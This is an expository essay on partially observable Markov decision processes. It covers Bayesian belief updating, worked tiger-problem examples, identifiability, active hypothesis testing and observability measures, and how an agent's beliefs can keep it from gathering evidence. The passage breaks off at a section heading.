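# Measuring an agent's beliefs when what it observes depends on what it does

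## Hidden states, observations that depend on actions, and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that has to act without seeing the state of its world. The agent must infer the state from observations, which may be noisy and which depend in part on what it has just done. The model comes from control theory and operations research in the 1960s. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought it to artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their opening example is a robot navigating a large office building. The robot has a map, but a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to its sensors, and it sometimes stays put when it tries to move. It might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, while allowing some chance that it is on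 the fifth.

Now suppose someone with a camera on every floor wants to grade the robot's beliefs. The camera shows the seventh floor, and the robot gave that floor a probability of one half. Whether this counts against the robot depends on what it could have found out.

### The parts of the model

At each step the world is in one of a finite set of states s, and the agent takes an action a. The action may change the state, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The agent receives an observation o and a reward that depends on the state and the action. The observation channel O(o | s, a) is the probability of observing o after action a has left the world in state s. The agent can't see the state directly, but it knows its history, which is the sequence of its actions and observations a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂ and so on.

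The a in O(o | s, a) means that the probability of an observation depends on the agent's action. A statistician usually works with data already collected, whereas an agent in a POMDP generates its own data by acting, and some actions produce useless data. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot with a "checkmail" action. In the mailroom, the sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 if mail is waiting and 0.05 if it isn't. Anywhere else, it always reports "no mail", even if mail is waiting. A robot that checks a hundred times from the hallway therefore learns nothing about the mail.

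*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) gives a starker case. An agent repeatedly chooses one of two coins to flip and wins if the coin lands on the winning face. One coin is fair whatever the hidden state is. The other wins more than half the time in one state and less than half the time in the other. If the agent flips only the fair coin, it wins half the time but learns nothing about which state it is in. To learn that, it has to flip the other coin and risk losing more often.

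POMDPs do not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the state of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues emphasize this because nearly every action does both. A robot that stops to ask for directions also delays itself, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end.

### Beliefs and how to update them

A belief is a probability distribution over the states. Unlike a single best guess, it records how uncertain the agent is. This matters for choosing actions, since a robot that is very unsure where it is should read the signs on the wall before it does anything else. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the current belief also captures all the information in the agent's history about the current state, provided the belief is "properly computed".

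Computing beliefs properly means using Bayes' rule. The belief b*(s) is the probability of state s given the history so far. After the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule updates b* in two steps.

Prediction: p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b*(s)

Correction: new b*(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · p(s′) / Σ O(o | s″, a) · p(s″), where the sum in the denominator runs over all states s″

The prediction step redistributes the old probabilities according to how the action may have changed the world. The correction step multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation was in that state, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

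Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal. The agent recognizes the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look the same. Moving east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a wall stops it at either end. The agent starts by giving each ordinary square a probability of one third. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east and again does not see the goal, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Both observations were the same, but by combining them with its actions the agent has learned that it is probably in the fourth square. If it had been in the second square, its second move east would most likely have taken it to the goal.

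People do get the two steps wrong. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) built a module that does this arithmetic for a large language model and gives it the resulting probabilities. They report that the first version of their published algorithm left out the prediction step, which gives wrong answers whenever the state can change.

The rule takes the agent's action as given, which works for an agent that learns from its own experience. Such an agent picks actions based on its history, so the probability of the choice is the same for every state compatible with that history and cancels in the division. If the choice also depended on the hidden state, it would itself be evidence about that state, and the rule would ignore it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) makes the general argument with an example from sports. An injured player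 knows about the injury and takes it into account when deciding whether to shoot. A coach who studies the record of shots and goals may not know about it, and since the injury affects both the decision and the result, the coach can draw the wrong conclusion. An outsider reading an agent's log can make the same mistake, because the agent sometimes acts on information the outsider doesn't have.

### The tiger problem

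The standard small example is the tiger problem of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The agent receives 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger behind the tiger's actual door with probability 0.85 and behind the other door with probability 0.15. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the agent's belief unchanged.

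Say the agent starts at 0.5 for each door and hears the tiger on the left. Its probability for "left" becomes

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

It listens again and hears "left" again:

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

If the second report had been "right", the two would have cancelled and the belief would have returned to 0.5. Each report multiplies or divides the odds by 0.85/0.15, roughly 5.7, so only the difference between the number of "left" reports and the number of "right" reports matters.

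With these payoffs, one report is too little to act on. At a belief of 0.85, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the reward of −1 for listening. At 0.97, it is worth about +6.7. With a single action left, opening a door is better than listening once the belief passes 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for an agent that starts at 0.5 and plays indefinitely, which is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they lowered the accuracy of listening to 0.65, the required lead grew to five.

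Opening a door, by contrast, gives the agent no information about where the tiger will be next. The tiger immediately moves to a random door, and the agent hears "left" or "right" with probability 0.5 each, wherever the tiger now is. Because these probabilities are the same for both states, they cancel in the correction step. The reward or penalty reveals only where the tiger was before it moved. So the belief of an agent that only opens doors stays at 0.5, however many doors it opens and however well it reasons.

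### What data can settle

In statistics, a parameter θ is identifiable from some data if different values of θ imply different probability distributions P_θ of the data. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) expresses this condition by requiring the mapping from θ to P_θ to be injective. In the tiger problem, the unknown is the tiger's location. When the agent listens, the probability of the report "left" is 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right, so the location is identifiable. When the agent opens a door, the probability is 0.5 for both locations, so the location is not identifiable. Whether a hidden state is identifiable can therefore depend on which actions are considered. Two states are indistinguishable under a set of actions if they give every observation the same probability under all of those actions.

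A state can be identifiable without the agent knowing it for certain. After two reports the agent's belief is 0.97, and it could still be wrong. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiable" in 1949, wanted to separate the uncertainty that comes from having few observations, which more listening reduces, from the limits that would remain with infinitely many.

The correct belief is still unique if the prior and the observation channel are known. In a version of this result, Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that any rule that computes each correct posterior from the previous one must agree with Bayes' rule on every belief the agent can reach and every observation with positive probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty for Bayesian analysis, and Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification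 concepts in Bayesian analysis*, explain why. If the prior is a proper probability distribution, the posterior exists whether or not the data identify the unknown. But the data cannot revise the relative probabilities of values that imply the same data. Those come from the prior, so two people whose priors differ on them will keep disagreeing forever, even if both calculate correctly.

So the agent that never listens has only one correct belief, 0.5, and never learns where the tiger is. Knowing the rules of the world perfectly may not help. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) constructs physical systems in which an object's orientation is hidden and only positions in a plane are visible. Different orientations produce identical observation histories, so even an agent that knows the dynamics exactly cannot tell them apart.

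### The true state, the reference posterior and the held belief

"Belief accuracy" can refer to a comparison between any two of three things: the true state; the reference posterior b*, which is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives from the agent's own history, a stated prior and a stated model; and the held belief b, which is the distribution the agent actually has, however it formed. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each a separate symbol. Its summary describes the problem as beliefs drifting away from the true state, but a central quantity in its mathematics compares the model's update with the Bayesian update from the same starting belief. These two comparisons can give different results, as the tiger problem shows. In every row below, the tiger is behind the left door and the prior is 0.5.

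| What the agent does | Reference posterior for "left" | Held belief for "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Never listens | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hears "left" twice and ignores it | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Hears "right" twice and updates correctly | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Hears "right" twice and becomes sure of "left" | 0.03 | 0.97 |

An evaluator who compares the last column with the tiger's true location gives the best mark to the agent that reasoned backwards and got lucky. The worst mark goes to the agent that did everything right with two misleading reports, which is bad luck of a kind that turns up about once in 44 pairs of listens. The agent that never listened and the one that ignored what it heard get the same mark, although only the latter made an error in reasoning. (The agent that never listened may have made a different mistake, in its choice of actions.)

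Chattopadhayay and Halder deliberately produced the case of ignored evidence. They ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the tiger problem with the correction step switched off in the module that supplied its beliefs. Over 25 episodes of at most 20 steps, the agent listened 19 times on average. The module returned 0.5 after every listen, and 23 of the episodes reached the step limit with the agent still listening. An agent that updated correctly would have reached 0.97 for one door or the other after fewer than three reports on average. The test is small and its outcome follows from the arithmetic, but it shows that a belief can stay at 0.5 even after the agent has received plenty of evidence.

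### Two questions about two sets of data

Boutilier and colleagues distinguish the observable history, which is all the agent has when it chooses an action, from the system trajectory, which records the actual states and actions. People generally look at the trajectory when they evaluate the agent. This raises the questions of what the agent can determine about the state from its data, and what can be determined about the agent's belief from the evaluator's data.

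Both are identification problems, which Basse and Bojinov describe as a link between "what we know" and "what we are trying to learn". The agent knows its history and is trying to learn the state. The evaluator knows the agent's actions, perhaps its statements, and often the state, and is trying to learn b.

The evaluator, like the agent, can be unable to learn what it needs from its observations. Suppose an agent with one action left opens the right-hand door. If it maximizes expected reward, it must have assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to the tiger being on the left. Beliefs of 0.91 and 0.9999 lead to the same action, so the evaluator cannot tell from the action which one the agent had. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the limits of evaluation, makes the general point that agents that behave identically give every evaluator identical observations.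 Language models are harder still to evaluate because their beliefs are not written down anywhere. Zou and colleagues take the belief to be implicit in the model's reasoning text or its internal activations, and consider precise recovery infeasible in practice.

The hidden state, here the tiger's location, affects what the agent believes only through the agent's history. An evaluator who already has that history therefore learns nothing more about b by looking behind the door.

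## Which states an agent's observations can tell apart

Bayes' rule shows why the office robot learns nothing about the mail by checking from the hallway. Take two hidden states s and s′ that do not change while the agent observes. If we divide the posterior probability of s by that of s′, the denominator in Bayes' rule cancels, which leaves

b*(s) / b*(s′) = (prior odds of s against s′) × O(o₁ | s, a₀) / O(o₁ | s′, a₀) × O(o₂ | s, a₁) / O(o₂ | s′, a₁) × …

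Each fraction on the right is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation in one state divided by its probability in the other. If both states give every observation the same probability under every action the agent takes, each ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many observations the agent makes. The uncertainty that remains in the reference posterior is the observation limit, and no reasoning from the same history could remove it. If an agent's odds between s and s′ changed anyway, the agent would be responding to something other than evidence.

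Only the odds between s and s′ stay fixed, though, and other probabilities can still change. Suppose the tiger may be old or young, both sound alike, and the keeper puts old tigers on the left 80% of the time and young ones on the right 80% of the time. The agent starts at 0.5 for each age. After it hears "left" twice, it believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left and with probability 0.78 that it is old. The odds of "old and left" against "young and left" are still 4 to 1, as at the start. This fits the definition of non-identifiability that the statistician Philip Dawid gave for Bayesian models in 1979, under which an unknown is non-identifiable if the data add nothing to prior knowledge of it once another unknown is given. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) reviews the definition and adds Dale Poirier's point that some learning about the non-identifiable unknown may still occur.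 In the example, the agent learns about the tiger's age only through what it already believed about the keeper.

When the state changes, the comparison has to cover whole sequences of observations. In the corridor of four squares, for example, the agent can learn which of the identical-looking squares it is in, because moving east from them leads to different places. Two starting states are indistinguishable if, for every sequence of actions, they give each sequence of observations the same probability. For systems without actions, the mathematician Ramon van Handel defines observability to mean that different priors over the starting state always predict different distributions of observation sequences. *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2018) builds on this definition.

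### Actions the agent lacks and actions it has not tried

The robot in the hallway could walk to the mailroom, where its sensor works. If it stays put, it misses forgone information, which is uncertainty that other available actions would have removed. If the mailroom were locked, the robot's history and reference posterior would be the same, but no available action would have removed the uncertainty. To tell these two cases apart, an evaluator needs to know which actions were available and what each would have shown.

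*Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) studies agents whose actions affect what they observe but don't change the state. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the state and knows the observation channel. If every pair of hypotheses has at least one action that gives them different observation distributions, the agent can make its probability of error as small as it likes by observing for long enough. If some pair has no such action, the probability of error can't fall below a certain positive value, however long the agent observes. For example, if there are only two hypotheses, both equally likely, and no action distinguishes them, every method of guessing is wrong half the time.

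An agent may also lack the memory to use an action it has. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) treats two histories as equivalent when no controller in a given family could get different future observations after them. A controller is a small program with a fixed number of internal states. A deterministic controller with one internal state can listen once and then open a door only if it has a clock, because otherwise it has to do the same thing at every step. Whether two histories are equivalent therefore depends partly on the agent.

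### How fast the evidence accumulates

When an action does separate two states, the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the speed of learning. If the true state is s and the agent takes action a, the logarithm of the odds of s against s′ grows with each observation by an average of

D(s‖s′; a) = Σₒ O(o | s, a) · log [O(o | s, a) / O(o | s′, a)]

The expected growth in log odds per observation is zero if the two observation distributions are identical, as they are for opening a door in the tiger problem, and positive otherwise. For listening, it is 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.15) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.85) ≈ 1.21. Odds of 99 to 1 are log odds of about 4.6, so an agent that starts at even odds reaches them, on average, by its fourth listen. If listening is only 65% accurate, the growth falls to about 0.19 per listen, and reaching the same odds takes 25 listens.

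The divergence is not symmetric, so how fast the agent learns can depend on which state is true. With the mail sensor's probabilities of 0.92 and 0.05, the robot's log odds in favor of the true state grow by about 2.48 per check in the mailroom if mail is waiting and by 2.21 if the box is empty. These figures are averages, and an unlucky agent's beliefs can still move in the wrong direction for a while.

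### Chernoff's test

With many hypotheses and many actions, an agent also has to decide which pair of hypotheses to try to tell apart. Herman Chernoff proposed a method in 1959, originally for two groups of hypotheses, and others extended it to any finite number. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, describe the problem as a POMDP whose state never changes, in which the agent is penalized for each observation and for a wrong final answer.

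Chernoff's agent repeats three steps. It finds the leader, which is the hypothesis that makes its history most probable. It then draws its next action from a probability distribution q over actions, chosen to make the smallest value of

Σₐ q(a) · D(leader‖rival; a)

over all the rivals as large as possible. In other words, it concentrates on the rival that is hardest to rule out. Finally, it checks whether the history is at least 1/c times as probable under the leader as under the best rival, where c is a small number fixed in advance. If so, it stops and names the leader.

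Nitinawarat and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, no test whose error goes to zero needs fewer observations than this one. If hypothesis i is true and the allowed error is small, the expected number of observations is close to −log(error probability) / D*, where D* is the smallest value of Σₐ q(a) · D(i‖j; a) over all hypotheses j ≠ i, with q chosen to make that smallest value as large as possible.

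One of their examples shows how much an agent gains by adapting to its observations. An event has happened at one of three places, each with a sensor, and the agent can read one sensor at a time. The sensor where the event happened reads 1 with probability ε, and the other two each read 1 with probability 1 − ε. The number of readings is fixed in advance. If the agent must also fix their order in advance, it does best by dividing its readings equally among the sensors. If it can adapt, it can always read the sensor at the place it currently thinks most likely. For ε = 0.15, their formulas imply that each additional reading eventually cuts the error probability by about 20% with the fixed schedule and by at least 25% with the adaptive one. With only two hypotheses and a fixed number of readings, adapting doesn't improve this rate, and the agent should repeat the most informative action.

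Chernoff's proof makes the strong assumption that every action separates every pair of hypotheses. The sensor at the first place violates it, because its readings are the same whether the event is at the second place or the third. Opening a door in the tiger problem also violates it, because doing so separates no hypotheses. The proof needs the assumption because the agent chooses its action based only on which hypothesis is leading, however small its lead. Early on, the leading hypothesis is often wrong, and the best action for confirming it may be a poor one for finding the true hypothesis. If every action separates every pair, the agent still learns something useful. Nitinawarat and colleagues warn that without the assumption, the leading hypothesis may converge to the true one too slowly or not at all.

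They fix this by making the agent occasionally choose an action uniformly at random, whatever it believes. The random choices grow further apart over time, for instance coming after observations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes ten in the first thousand. They are rare enough to have almost no effect on long-run performance, but frequent enough to correct a wrong leader, as long as every pair has some action that separates it. Naghshvar and Javidi remove the assumption differently. Their agent first picks actions that between them separate all pairs, and starts testing the leader only once it has reached a certain confidence.

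Both versions give the agent a reason to explore that does not depend on its current beliefs. An agent that only maximizes expected reward may lack one, and its beliefs can then keep it from ever taking the informative action.

### Observability as a number

Chernoff's agent can look at the same state as often as it wants. In most POMDPs the state moves between observations, so the agent may get only one look at it before it changes. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, use a condition on how much one look has to tell, which Even-Dar and colleagues introduced in 2007. Write Ob for the distribution of the next observation that someone with belief b would predict. The channel is γ-observable if, for every two beliefs b and b′,

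‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. Different beliefs must predict different observations, and the difference between the predictions must be at least the fraction γ of the difference between the beliefs.

In the tiger problem, γ is 0.7 for listening when reports are 85% accurate. Someone who believes the tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.9 expects the report "left" with probability 0.78, and someone who believes it with probability 0.5 expects that report with probability 0.5. Their beliefs differ by 0.4 for each door, and their predictions differ by 0.7 times as much, or 0.28, for each report. If reports are only 65% accurate, γ drops to 0.3, and for opening a door it is 0. Golowich and colleagues give the example of a sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, for which γ is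 1/2.

Two different beliefs about the state can give the same distribution of observations, even when every pair of states gives different ones. For example, an agent might be in one of four rooms, arranged in two rows and two columns, with a sensor that reports either the row or the column of its room, each with probability 1/2. Any two rooms give different distributions of reports. But if the agent is equally likely to be in either room on one diagonal, each of the four possible reports has probability 1/4, and the same is true for the other diagonal, so γ is 0. This doesn't matter if the agent stays in its room, since a few reports will give it both the row and the column, but it does matter if the agent moves after every report. Golowich and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the weaker condition on pairs of states does not make planning easy.

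Observability protects against a bad prior. A filter is the rule that updates a belief after each action and observation, and it is stable if two observers with different priors who see the same history end up with nearly the same belief. Golowich and colleagues prove that, if one observer starts with the true prior and the other with a uniform one, the expected distance between their beliefs after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ · S, where S is the number of states. For the sensor with γ = 1/2, this bound halves about every 11 steps. The earlier proof by Even-Dar and colleagues gave a slower, polynomial rate.

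A stable filter can still leave the state uncertain. McDonald and Yüksel distinguish two reasons why a filter may stop depending on its prior. The observations may be informative enough to correct the prior, or the state may move around so much that the prior no longer matters. Opening a door in the tiger problem is an example of the second, since any two observers immediately assign probability 0.5 to each door and neither knows where the tiger is. Van Handel's *Observability and nonlinear filtering* (2007) shows exactly when filters are stable for one class of systems with finitely many states. Golowich and colleagues state the corresponding condition for finite models in general, which is that whenever two priors predict the same observations, the state distributions that follow from them must merge over time. The observations therefore need to distinguish only those differences between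 priors that the dynamics do not erase.

Observability also has practical drawbacks. It requires at least as many possible observations as states, and Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, prove that finding the largest γ for a given channel is NP-hard. They propose a weaker condition that a computer can check efficiently. A channel is ρ-decodable if there is a way of guessing the state from a single observation that is right with probability at least ρ, whichever state is the true one. The sensor in the four rooms is 1/2-decodable even though its γ is 0: on hearing the row, guess one of the two rooms in it at random, and do the same for a column. (The number needs some care. Pure guessing among S states already achieves 1/S, so a completely useless sensor for the tiger would also be 1/2-decodable.)

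Their planning method does not need the filter to forget quickly. If a guess is right half the time, the chance that seven guesses in a row are all wrong is less than 1%, so the state was almost certainly "revealed" at some recent step, although the agent doesn't know which. The method tracks how long ago the last correct guess probably was. Dobson and colleagues also show that informative observations alone do not guarantee that a filter forgets a wrong prior quickly. They construct a system that meets a version of observability based on squared distances but takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states to forget a wrong prior.

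### When actions depend on past observations

Much of the theory of filters comes from systems that nobody controls, such as a signal picked up through noise. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, caution that the theory's results "do not directly apply" once an agent chooses actions. The current belief is enough to predict how the belief will develop in an uncontrolled system, but it may not be when an agent is acting. Suppose an agent opens a door if its first report was "left" and keeps listening if it was "right". If two runs start with different reports and later reports cancel these out, the belief is 0.5 in both runs, but the agent will act differently in each and so receive different information.

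The agent's policy also determines which observation channel it uses. A proof that a particular channel corrects a wrong prior doesn't help if the agent uses that channel only after some histories. The theorem of Golowich and colleagues holds for any policy, but in their model the channel does not depend on the action, so the agent cannot avoid informative observations. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the tiger problem, in which the agent can open doors instead of listening.

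Kara and Yüksel give another condition that works for every policy, provided that the wrong prior does not exclude a state that the true prior allows. Let δ(Q) be the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states, and δ(T) the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two states under the same action. The expected distance between the two beliefs shrinks at every step if

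α = (1 − δ(T)) · (2 − δ(Q))

is less than 1. For an agent that only listens to the tiger, δ(T) is 0 because the tiger stays put and δ(Q) is 0.3, so α is 1.7 and the condition gives no guarantee, although listening does in fact correct a wrong prior. Oddly, making the channel *noisier* makes α smaller. The condition works through the movement of the state, and what it guarantees is that observers will agree, which is useful to someone who worries about a badly chosen prior but says little about how much the agent knows.

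### When the agent does not know its own sensor

So far the agent has known how reliable its observations are. Suppose instead that the agent in the tiger problem knows only that listening is right either 85% or 15% of the time. At 15%, listening is as informative as at 85%, but it usually indicates the wrong door. The agent now has four hypotheses, one for each combination of tiger position and accuracy, and starts by giving each a probability of one quarter.

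| Tiger | Listening is right | Probability of the report "left" | After two "left" reports | After then finding the reward on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% | 0.85 | 0.485 | 0.97 |
| Right | 15% | 0.85 | 0.485 | 0 |
| Left | 15% | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Right | 85% | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0 |

"Tiger left, sensor correct 85% of the time" and "tiger right, sensor correct 15% of the time" predict the same reports. The other two hypotheses also predict the same reports as each other. Two "left" reports make the first pair much more probable than the second, but each pair includes one hypothesis with the tiger on the left and one with it on the right. The agent's belief about the door therefore stays at 0.5 however many reports it hears. It does learn that the tiger is on the left *if* the sensor works properly, but it has no way to find out whether the sensor does.

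Opening a door settles this. If the agent opens the right-hand door and finds the reward, the tiger was on the left, and the agent can be 97% sure that listening is right 85% of the time. The tiger then moves to a random door, so the agent no longer knows where it is, but a single report of "left" now raises the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.83. As when the agent knew its sensor's accuracy, opening a door gives no information about where the tiger will be next. But the agent now also learns how to interpret every later report.

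A prior that favors one kind of sensor also breaks the tie, but only partly. If the agent gives the working sensor a probability of 3/4, a long run of mostly "left" reports raises its belief in the left door to 3/4 and no further, because it cannot become surer of the door than it is of the sensor. Researchers who use the tiger problem with an unknown error rate have generally built in such an assumption. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) uses a prior with an expected error of 37.5%. Under that prior, if the true error rate were 15%, the belief of an agent that only listened would level off at about 0.97. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) restricts the unknown parameter to values between 0 and 0.5, which excludes the reversed sensor. These choices are sensible, but some of the agent's confidence then comes from the experimenter's choice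 of prior. An evaluator who computes a reference posterior for such an agent has to state the prior over sensors as well as the prior over doors.

The same problem arises whenever an agent has to learn a POMDP from its actions and observations. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) notes that the agent can learn the model only up to a relabeling of the hidden states, and that observed rewards or outside knowledge can determine the labels. In finance, for instance, an analyst can tell which state is the bull market from how the indicators look in each state.

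Some ambiguities are more serious than relabeling. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) shows that when two hidden states have the same observation distribution, no method can be guaranteed to recover every such model, even if we ignore labels. Some individual models may still be recoverable. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs two three-state POMDPs that differ internally but give the same distribution of observations under every sequence of actions. An agent that can't tell which of the two it is in can still predict everything it will see. Models that do without hidden states are based on this idea. The agent can also plan for goals that it can observe, but it can't pursue a goal such as "be in hidden state 2", because that goal means something different in each model.

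### Which unresolved distinctions matter

An agent can often choose the better action without knowing the state, because two states that it can't tell apart may call for the same action. The theory of partial monitoring formalizes this for repeated decisions in which the agent sees neither the outcome nor its own loss, only a signal after each action that depends on the action and the outcome. The agent's regret is how much more loss it accumulates than it would have by always taking the best action.

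*Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spam filter that can put an email in the inbox, put it in the spam folder, or ask the user. Asking incurs a loss of c, and misfiling an email incurs a loss of 1. The filter learns whether an email was spam only if it asks. The paper's other example is a service that answers questions with a cheap language model or pays for a stronger one. If it sends the cheap model's answer, it never learns whether that answer was right.

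A game of this kind is globally observable if the agent can work out the difference in loss between any two actions from the signals of all its actions together. Formally, for every pair of actions a and b there must be a function w such that, for every outcome o,

loss(a, o) − loss(b, o) = Σ꜀ w(c, signal(c, o))

where the sum runs over all the actions c. The spam filter meets this condition because asking reveals the outcome, and the outcome determines the losses. The agent does not have to identify the outcome in general. If there were two kinds of spam that the user's answers didn't distinguish, the filter could never learn their proportions, but since both cost the same to misfile it wouldn't need to.

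*An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) summarizes how regret depends on observability. Without global observability the game is "hopeless", because in the worst case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T and the agent never improves. With it, regret grows at most like T^(2/3), or like √T if the agent can compare actions that are close competitors using the signals from those actions themselves. Ignoring constants, regret after a million rounds is 1,000,000, 10,000 or 1,000 in the three cases. The spam filter's game is hopeless if the filter cannot ask. If it can ask but asking carries a loss of more than 0.5, asking is never the best action for its own sake, since even a coin toss loses only 0.5 on average. The filter then has to take actions it would otherwise avoid to get information, and its regret grows like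 T^(2/3).

In partial monitoring, the agent's actions don't change the outcomes that come later. For a single decision with a hidden state, *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* gives a simple criterion. Compare the best an agent can do with its history and the best it could do if it saw the state. The two are equal exactly when some single action is optimal in every state that the history leaves possible (strictly, in a set of states with posterior probability 1). For two actions, the expected loss from not seeing the state is

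½ · (E|δ| − |E δ|)

where δ is the difference in cost between the actions in a given state and E is the average over the reference posterior. If δ has the same sign in every possible state, this is zero. For an agent that has to open one of the tiger's doors at a belief of 0.5, δ is +110 or −110 with equal probability, and the formula gives 55. This checks out: an agent that saw the tiger would earn 10, and one that guesses earns −45 on average.

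In that work, Meng, Austin and Achim measure how often such conflicts occur in a simulated physical system. The agent sees an object's position but not its orientation, and has to choose between two programs of motion to bring the object close to a goal. In half of the 1,536 histories in each test set, two mirror-image orientations of the object fit the observations equally well. Each history came with 25 different goals, which made 38,400 decisions per set. In this test, the agent knew the dynamics exactly and computed the best action without error, so any loss came from missing information.

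Among the decisions with an ambiguous orientation, the best actions for the two orientations were opposite in 27% of cases in one test set and 30% in the other. In the rest, the same action was best for both, so not knowing the orientation added no loss. Averaged over all the decisions, the unavoidable loss, measured in squared distance from the goal, was 0.33 in the first set and 0.40 in the second. These percentages depend on the goals and on the symmetry that the researchers built in, so they don't show how often real robots face such conflicts.

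In the other half of the histories, the object went through one more rotation, about a different axis. That left only one orientation compatible with the observations, and the unavoidable loss fell to zero. The researchers decided which histories included the extra rotation, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would have chosen it.

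## How a belief can steer the agent away from evidence against it

In that experiment, the researchers chose the extra rotation. An agent left to itself chooses its own actions, and it does so according to what it believes. Its belief determines its action, the action determines what it can observe, and the observation updates the belief. An agent that thinks an option is bad will avoid it, and then it gets no further evidence about that option. If the action it prefers gives the same observations whether its belief is true or false, the belief never moves again. (Researchers who study a related problem in language-model agents call it information self-locking.)

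### Giving up on a good option

Suppose an agent is in a world that is either good or bad and never changes. It repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky option, which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability of getting 1 from the risky option is 0.7 in the good world and 0.3 in the bad world. Only the risky option gives any information about which world the agent is in. The agent starts 60% sure that the world is good, and it always chooses the option with the higher expected immediate reward.

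If b is the agent's belief that the world is good, the risky option has an expected payoff of 0.7b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.4b. This is at least 0.5 when b is at least 0.5, so the agent begins with the risky option. Each success multiplies the odds of the good world by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. As with the reports about the tiger, only the difference between the two counts matters. When failures first outnumber successes by one, the odds are 1.5 × 3/7 ≈ 0.64 and the belief is about 0.39, so the agent switches to the safe option. The safe option gives it no evidence about which world it is in, so its belief stays at 0.39 and it never switches back. Every agent that switches does so at this belief, because the difference changes by one at a time.

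To find how often this happens in the good world, let x be the probability that failures ever get one ahead. The first attempt fails with probability 0.3, and the agent quits. Otherwise failures have to gain two, one after the other, which has probability x². So

x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. Successes outnumber failures in the long run, so the answer is 3/7, or about 43%. Most of these agents quit after a single failed attempt, which happens 30% of the time. In the bad world, the same reasoning gives x = 0.7 + 0.3x², whose only solution between 0 and 1 is 1, so every agent eventually quits.

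A belief of 0.39 is the correct posterior for an agent that has quit, although it looks like bad reasoning to someone who knows that the world is good. In the good world, 43% of agents settle on this belief permanently and lose an average of 0.2 per round. Among 1,000 agents whose worlds match the prior, 600 are in the good world and 400 in the bad one. About 257 of the 600 quit, and so do all 400 in the bad world. Of the 657 agents that quit, 257 are therefore in the good world, which is 39%. If the agent made a mistake, it was giving up the only action that could have given it more evidence.

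An overly optimistic agent doesn't get stuck this way. In the bad world, it keeps taking the risky option and seeing failures until it changes its mind.

### Why stopping can be rational

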